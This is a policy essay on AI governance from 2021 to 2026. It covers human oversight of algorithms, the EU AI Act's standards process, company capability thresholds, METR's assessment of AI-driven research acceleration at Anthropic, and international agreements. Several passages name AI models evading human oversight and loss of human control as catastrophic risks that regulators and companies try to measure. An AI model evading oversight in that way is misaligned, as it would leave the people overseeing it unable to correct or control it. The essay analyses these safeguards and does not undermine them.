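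These experiments undermine the assumption that an overseer with the right training and an override button will catch most of the serious errors. They do not show that organisations should remove either the person or the machine. If a system is right often enough, a person who follows it too readily will still do better than a person working alone. The experiments also contained far more errors than a good product would make. The results could therefore overstate how well people would oversee such a product as easily as understate it, because people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one.

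Green proposed requiring agencies to show that people can oversee a particular algorithm before relying on human oversight to justify using it. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Scanning software adds images of weapons to scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A bank could add known errors to its loan officers' queue and measure what share they caught. Someone would still have to decide what share was good enough, but an inspector could check the figure.

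### Where an open standard can adapt

Defenders of open wording can reply that no fixed rule would suit every system. A warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so it could be hit if an officer had to approve each shot. A bank has days to reconsider a loan, so a quick approval from a tired employee would be too little control. Words such as "appropriate" and "effective" let the requirement vary with the time available and the harm at stake, as the rule against careless driving does.

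This is a good argument when someone other than the system's user decides what the words require and others can learn from the decision. The AI Act has regulators who can inspect products and a court whose interpretation applies throughout the EU. Aggrieved borrowers and job applicants would bring that court cases, and it could eventually settle what "effective" oversight means, as it did with "meaningful information".

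Weapons get much less outside review than products do. States normally review the legality of their own weapons, largely in secret, and the CCW has no court to decide between Turkey's and Panama's readings of "control". People killed in an attack cannot ask for the officer's reasoning, and their families may never learn that a machine chose the target. A flexible standard can still guide a conscientious officer deciding whether to launch a munition, but if she judges badly, usually only her own government can find out.

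## How the EU left the meaning of its AI law to standards bodies, 2021 to 2026

EU legislators wrote the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in general terms and left much of the detail to two private standards organisations. By December 2026 the EU had formally accepted only one of the resulting standards, and legislators had postponed the duties by a year or more, partly because the others were late. The draft standard on risk lets the company that provides the system decide how much risk is acceptable.

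### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Legislators state what a product must achieve, and engineers work out how to achieve it and test it. EU law on toys, for example, forbids small parts that could choke a toddler, and a standard gives the size of a cylinder that parts must not fit inside. In February 2026 the European Commission described the five steps of the method as it applies to AI, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

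1. Legislators set "essential requirements". For high-risk AI these are mainly in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 17 adds a duty to run a quality management system.
2. The Commission formally requests standards that cover the requirements.
3. Two associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. They consult the public, and their national members normally vote on the result.
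4. The Commission assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law.

The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request*. A company that builds a credit-scoring tool may show in some other way that it complies, but then it has to make the whole case itself. If it has followed a cited standard, an authority that thinks the tool breaks the law has to overcome the presumption. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

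### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires providers to manage their systems' risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must reduce those risks as far as technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", though the legislators did not specify by whom.

Even before the Act, the Commission's expert group asked developers in its 2019 ethics guidelines to prevent "unacceptable harm" and to document their reasons when they traded one value against another. The guidelines were voluntary, so each developer decided for itself which harms were acceptable.

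The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already contained nearly the same phrase as the final Article 9, and in three years of negotiation, negotiators specified neither a level of risk nor a method for choosing one. The Act did add outside review. The provider still judges first, and for most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, it also assesses its own compliance before selling the system. But a national authority can now disagree with the provider, and a court can overrule both.

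The Commission passed the question to JTC 21, which issued its draft standard on risk in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires a provider to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the results with its own criteria. It then reduces the risks that exceed those criteria and evaluates what remains. It must take account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as what people currently and generally accept as good practice.

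Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 4 of every 100 suitable applicants. A provider that set its limit at 5 can sell the tool, while one that set its limit at 3 has to improve it first. Both have followed the draft's process. If the final standard keeps this approach and the Commission cites it, authorities will have to start by presuming that both providers comply with Article 9. Each provider would need evidence for its limit, which an annex to the draft covers. But if most tools on the market wrongly reject 4 or 5 of every 100 suitable applicants, good practice will support the looser limit.

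The drafters borrowed heavily from product safety standards, especially ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices and also leaves acceptable levels of risk to the manufacturer. That works reasonably well for devices, partly because outside assessors examine the riskier ones before sale, and partly because doctors can weigh a known rate of injury against the benefit to the same patient. It is harder to say what probability of racial discrimination would be acceptable in a hiring tool, especially when the employer gets the benefit and the applicant bears the harm. The draft has an annex on how to set criteria for interfering with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", which means that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

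### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, two months after the Commission proposed the Act |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, for delivery by the end of April 2025 |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems with their detail and scope |
| Later in 2025 | The Commission replaces its request with one that matches the final Act |
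| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| May 2026 | JTC 21's draft on risk management is ready for public comment |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish their first finished standard for the Act, and the amendments that postpone the high-risk duties take effect |
| 14 October 2026 | That standard becomes the first to carry a presumption of compliance |
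| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of a suite of related standards. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to the Commission's October decision. The risk standard is still a draft, and some of its requirements depend on another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

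The timetable was probably never realistic. According to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a project record from the German standards body DIN, work on the risk standard formally began on 9 April 2024, just over a year before the original deadline. The committee took two years to produce a draft for comment.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start date for the listed uses by 16 months. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also blamed delays, unrelated to JTC 21, in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing compliance.

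### Why the standards were late

Some of the delay arose because the Commission sent its first request before legislators had agreed on the Act, so the drafters were working from a text that was still changing. They also could not simply adopt the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17.

Technical immaturity also seems to have mattered. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it mainly complained about the detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under the checklist it used, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", include reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively, and avoid interpreting the law. An engineer can meet these requirements for a toy's small parts, but it is difficult to see how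 anyone could write a reproducible test for "acceptable" risk without interpreting the word.

That makes it hard to separate technical problems from disputes about values. A committee that cannot agree on a test for discrimination may lack a good method, or its members may disagree about which discrimination matters. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the AI Act's standards, lists as separate challenges the complicated relations among stakeholders and the difficulty of setting thresholds. JTC 21 keeps its working papers confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how much time its members spent arguing about values. The risk draft sets no level, which avoids the largest of these arguments and may have saved time.

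The evidence for a shortage of experts is indirect. The Commission acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms struggle with standards work because it is long and expensive and they lack the relevant skills. These obstacles probably explain who is missing from the committee better than they explain the delay.

Industry pressure explains the postponement of the law better than it explains the late drafts. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. EU politicians then presented the amendments as a way to reduce burdens and protect competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments did not go far enough. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". None of this shows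 that companies deliberately delayed the committee, and a company that expected to have to comply had a good reason to want the standards early.

The effort to catch up could also make outside objections less effective. The measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allow the two bodies to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation goes well, and leave the comments for the next edition. The consultation is outsiders' main chance to object to a draft. If CEN and CENELEC take this route with the risk standard, a consumer group could point out a serious gap and the Commission could still cite the text unchanged.

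### Who sits on the committee

The Commission has no official figures on whom JTC 21's members work for, and the available counts conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 55% of them represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

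Both figures could be roughly right if some of the independents are consultants, whom the campaigners counted with the companies. We cannot check, because the committee's online list of members shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also forbids experts to reveal one another's affiliations without consent when they pass on information from meetings.

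Some groups outside the large technology companies do have influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards. The European trade union confederation chairs a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Seven Commission officials attend as non-voting observers.

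The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the group argued that private bodies should not write such rules behind closed doors, particularly when the rules affect fundamental rights. It asked for the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes to be made public, for consultants to name their clients, and for a better balance of interests.

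The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise, much of it in industry, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems. It also argued that the public's right to see EU law does not cover drafts, which have no legal effect until the Commission cites them, and that releasing the working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It pointed to its own reviews as a safeguard.

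The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in November 2026. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review", but suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent.

The review is a real but limited safeguard. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in the technical content. If the final risk standard sets no acceptable level of risk, the Commission cannot insert one. It could reject the standard and write its own "common specifications" under the Act, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

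The campaigners' objection is stronger for some standards than for others. Engineers know more than legislators about what size of toy can block a child's throat, but they have no comparable expertise on how much discrimination a society should tolerate. JTC 21 has not really claimed such expertise, and its draft leaves the judgement to providers, who have an even more direct interest in the answer than the committee.

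### What a management-system certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. To be certified, a company must show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects its failures. The certificate shows that this system exists and meets the standard in the part of the business it covers, but not that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

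The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for Article 17 because its overall aim and its concept of risk differ from the AI Act's. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives. If a hiring tool discriminates, the risks to the company include a lawsuit and bad publicity. The AI Act is concerned with the risk that an applicant is unfairly denied a job. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with the Act in asking companies to consider effects on individuals, but a company could manage its own risks well and still leave most of the risks to applicants in place. The EU's draft on risk explicitly excludes "risk faced by organizations".

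EN 18286 follows Article 17 more closely. In its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), the British standards company BSI noted that Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 provides. BSI has an interest in finding such gaps because it sells services in this area, but the Commission reached a similar conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 is still a process standard. When the duties begin, a provider that follows it today will be presumed to meet the quality management requirements, but there will be no presumption that its system's remaining risks are acceptable.

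A process is easier to agree on than an outcome. People who hold opposing views of fairness can all accept that a company should write down its criteria before testing, name a responsible manager and keep the results. The same steps suit a hospital's triage tool and a bank's credit score, even though no single error rate would suit both. They also leave records that an inspector can question, such as a provider's statement that it accepts 5 wrongful rejections in 100.

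But a company can follow an orderly process and still make a bad decision, and a certificate would look the same for the provider with a limit of 3 and the one with a limit of 5. Customers may also mistake the certificate for a judgment of the product itself. New York City's council specified how to measure bias in hiring but set no threshold, while JTC 21's draft leaves both the measure and the threshold to the provider. The committee has reached something like Sunstein's agreement on particulars about procedure, but the meaning of "acceptable" is as incompletely specified as it was in 2019.

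National authorities could recover some of what this loses by comparing the criteria that different providers set. A provider with a much looser limit than its competitors would have to justify it, and repeated decisions might gradually define "acceptable" more precisely, as precedents do for "careless driving".

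## Company promises on dangerous AI capabilities, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build the most capable AI models were setting their own risk limits well before the EU's standards committee proposed that providers should. Since 2023 they have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards or a halt. Some thresholds are fairly precise, but each company wrote its own, and several have since made their promises depend on what rivals do. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met one of its thresholds, its policy did not require it to stop.

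### The promise at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that they included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Among the signatories were OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

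Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* makes clear that each company was to judge for itself what was intolerable, so two signatories could accept very different risks and both keep their promises.

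The signatories knew their thresholds differed. Anthropic had published its thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. A common threshold would have required at least two of them to rewrite a policy they had recently adopted, so the loose wording probably made the agreement possible. The agreement also obliged the other companies to put thresholds in writing, which most had not done.

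### Four companies, two dangers

The tables below compare four signatories on two dangers: AI that helps with biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's terms come from the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026. The other terms come from frameworks published in 2025 by OpenAI (April), Google DeepMind (September) and xAI (August).

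**Help with biological weapons**

| Company | Trigger | Evidence | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Its own tests and reasoning, set out in a risk report | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its existing ones |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Automated tests and closer expert study, which an internal safety group reviews | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
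| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a "severe" scale | Early-warning tests | Tighter security, and an internal body must approve the safety case before release |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | The measured answer rate | No release until the rate is lower |

**AI that speeds up AI research**

| Company | Trigger | Evidence | Promised response |
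|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or it observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to AI | Its own data and judgement | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report |
| OpenAI | Lower level: the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Upper level: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | As for weapons | Lower level: stronger security. Upper level: a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards |
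| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past, or could replace any Google team working on AI at a similar cost | Early-warning tests | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| xAI | None specific to AI research | None | None |

The first three companies describe the weapons danger in much the same way, but xAI measures how often a model complies with requests for help. A model that knew exactly how to make a pathogen but refused 96% of such requests would pass xAI's test, even though its knowledge would put it over the other three companies' thresholds. The results might be similar in practice, because the others would also release such a model if they considered its safeguards strong enough. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is the most precise figure in either table, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is,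 because a determined person can ask more than twenty times.

The differences over AI research matter more. Suppose AI doubled a company's rate of progress. Anthropic would have met its threshold, whereas OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed at which it promised to halt. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether twice as fast is "substantially" faster. All three signed the same commitment on intolerable risk, yet the same event would have different consequences at each.

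### How the promises became looser

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months and to keep a safety margin large enough that a model would not reach a threshold even with a sixfold increase in effective training compute. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had not been designed to establish the margin. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. It also dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one. These explanations were reasonable, but Anthropic had responded to missing its precise requirements by loosening them.

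The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

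The two lists can differ widely. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a *new* biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, meaning it could resist very capable state attackers. Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones and will cover more kinds of misuse.

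It still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It makes no promise to wait when rivals are close behind and at least one of them can't make that argument, though it says it might pause anyway.

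OpenAI added a similar condition in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risk has changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

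Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. It says that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. But when several companies each make their restraint conditional on everyone else's, they could all go ahead while sincerely regretting it. In Rawls's terms, the promises have become a *modus vivendi*, a truce of convenience. The original promise to pause was quite clear, and Anthropic gave it up because of competition, not vague wording.

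### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research took several attempts to define. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. The two differ because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the results.

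In the policy's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so a normal year brings a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it, AI would have doubled progress but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. The company admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

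Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

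The non-profit evaluator METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. It calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The estimate was not nearly accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR (2026) had also criticised the previous report in May, finding that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was too small and too coarse to support the conclusion.

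METR published a much larger study on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

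METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The stated aim of the redactions, to avoid helping competitors, is plausible, but it would also suit a company guarding its lead. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator judge the evidence.

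Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in an earlier amendment the company had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new one, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by what it expected future models to do, not by what it had observed from current models. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, so expecting one was enough. The day before the new amendment, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest released model that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

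Other people read the same definition differently. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the assessment that the threshold "has already been crossed". The main problem is that the evidence does not distinguish between 1.4 and 2.8, which no drafter could have fixed. Vagueness matters less here, because the definition contains a number, a baseline and a footnote on arithmetic. But the words "or expect" did help, because they let Anthropic act on a forecast without first settling whether the current figure was close enough to 2.

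The practical consequences are less dramatic than the announcement. Meeting the threshold requires the stronger security, logging and testing in the table. The promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and they also depend on its competitors. The first promise probably did not apply, because OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November, and it would be hard for Anthropic to find clear evidence that no rival would soon build such a model. The second would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence that every rival at that level could show its risks were contained.

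### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025, which independent experts had drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, and the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

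The Act defines systemic risk loosely, as a risk from the most advanced capabilities that could have a significant impact on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The drafters of the code made this more specific by naming four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
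- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. For each one, they must define measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and explain why the risk at a given tier is acceptable. The code therefore specifies which dangers count, which the Seoul text did not, but developers still propose how much risk to accept. Unlike under the Seoul text, they must send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, so a company that chose an absurdly high limit would have to defend it to a regulator. Since August 2026, the office has had the power to demand information, restrict a model or seek a fine.

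Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the full code, but Google complained that parts of it might depart from EU copyright law, slow down approvals or expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach.

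Only Meta's complaint about uncertainty is an objection to vague wording, and Meta also made the opposite complaint, that the code asked for too much. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks, which has the most open-ended judgements, and rejected the chapter on copyright, where it could see fairly well what compliance would cost. This looks more like a dispute over interests than a disagreement that vague wording had hidden.

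### The call to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. To "pace" development can mean to slow it a little, hold it to a fixed speed, or keep the ability to slow it later, and their request required only the last of these.

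Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported favourable responses from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose company owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of them had to accept a numerical limit on the pace of development. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself.

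The numbers came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess their models' risks.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A "speed limit" would stop a much stronger model from helping to build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
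5. The government could block training that it judged too risky.

Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time and that Anthropic has also delayed its next model. The rule is easy to check from inside the company, but researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, and someone has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and which research is aimed at capabilities rather than safety. Lorica had already asked what would count as AI-driven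 self-improvement under such a law.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a critic who wants companies to stop altogether, found the offer almost too small to discuss. He optimistically assumes that once AI starts to improve itself fully, it will take six more generations of Claude models to reach the most dangerous level. Waiting 14 days each time would add twelve weeks in total, while waiting 90 days would add about a year and a half, so the choice of number matters far more than agreement on the principle.

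None of the three executives who supported the September call appears to have endorsed the November rules by 5 December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the law to suit itself. Five days of silence is weak evidence of disagreement, since companies often take longer than that to respond to a draft law. But the September supporters could each imagine a slowdown that suited them, and a rival slightly behind has reason to dislike a rule that would stop it from using its best model for two or three months.

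Anthropic will soon have to be more specific as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research by mid-January 2027.

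## What governments have agreed about frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have issued joint texts about frontier AI, most of which impose no obligations. The broad declarations that both the United States and China accepted committed either country to very little. Some narrower promises led to practical work, such as a shared scientific report. The newest agreement is a plan for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, but so far they have done little beyond announcing it.

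### Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, issued the Bletchley Declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. Governments that feared terrorists with a pathogen could accept that sentence, as could governments that feared losing control of a model.

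The signatories resolved to study the risks together and to develop safety policies in their own countries, while recognising that their approaches might differ. A government could have done nothing afterwards without clearly breaking these commitments.

Many of these governments supported an international scientific report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which appeared in full in January 2025 and in a second edition in February 2026. Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test models. But fewer governments supported the practical work than supported the declaration. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to work on testing models before release.

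At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which also produced the companies' safety commitments, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and promised to work on common thresholds for "severe" risk. They named relevant abilities, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, and wanted proposals before the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign.

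This was a sensible way to postpone a hard question, and it had worked in negotiations to protect the ozone layer. But the Paris summit in February 2025 ended without common thresholds, and companies continued to set their own.

### A convention with two ways out

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only one of these texts written as a binding treaty. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day, and Canada and Japan signed later. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out the terms, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

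The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to make the whole life cycle of AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Parties must provide remedies for people whose rights a system violates, assess risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties cover both frontier models and much simpler software.

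Two clauses narrow the convention considerably. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each party can choose whether to apply the same duties to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

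Suppose a welfare office and a bank use the same model to assess people. The welfare office has to follow the convention's rules, while the bank's duties depend on which option its government picked. If an intelligence agency uses the model to look for spies, the government does not have to apply the convention. For a frontier developer that sells to all three, the convention would be weakest for the customer with the most dangerous uses.

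During the negotiations, the United States and several other countries reportedly wanted to exclude private companies, while the European Commission wanted to include them. As well as using vague wording such as "appropriate", the negotiators required each party to declare which option it had chosen, so anyone can look up what a government thinks it has promised. The national security clause has no such requirement, so outsiders may never learn how often a government relies on it.

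### One sentence on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments put the sentence in their written accounts of the meeting.

The sentence created no new duty for the United States, which had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, and the two leaders set up no way to check each other's compliance. But it is much more specific than "AI should remain under human control", because it specifies which decision must stay under human control. Biden and Xi could also agree to it for different reasons. One might fear a software fault and the other might fear losing authority over his own generals. This makes it the closest thing to Sunstein's agreement on particulars that the two countries have reached on AI.

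Even so, the commitment to human control covers only the final decision to launch. If early-warning software reported 200 incoming missiles and gave a president eight minutes to respond, the decision would still be his, but everything he knew about the attack would come from a machine. Keeping AI out of early warning would require additional wording.

### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement, which called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain declined to sign, although it is hard to think of a government that would object to any of those adjectives.

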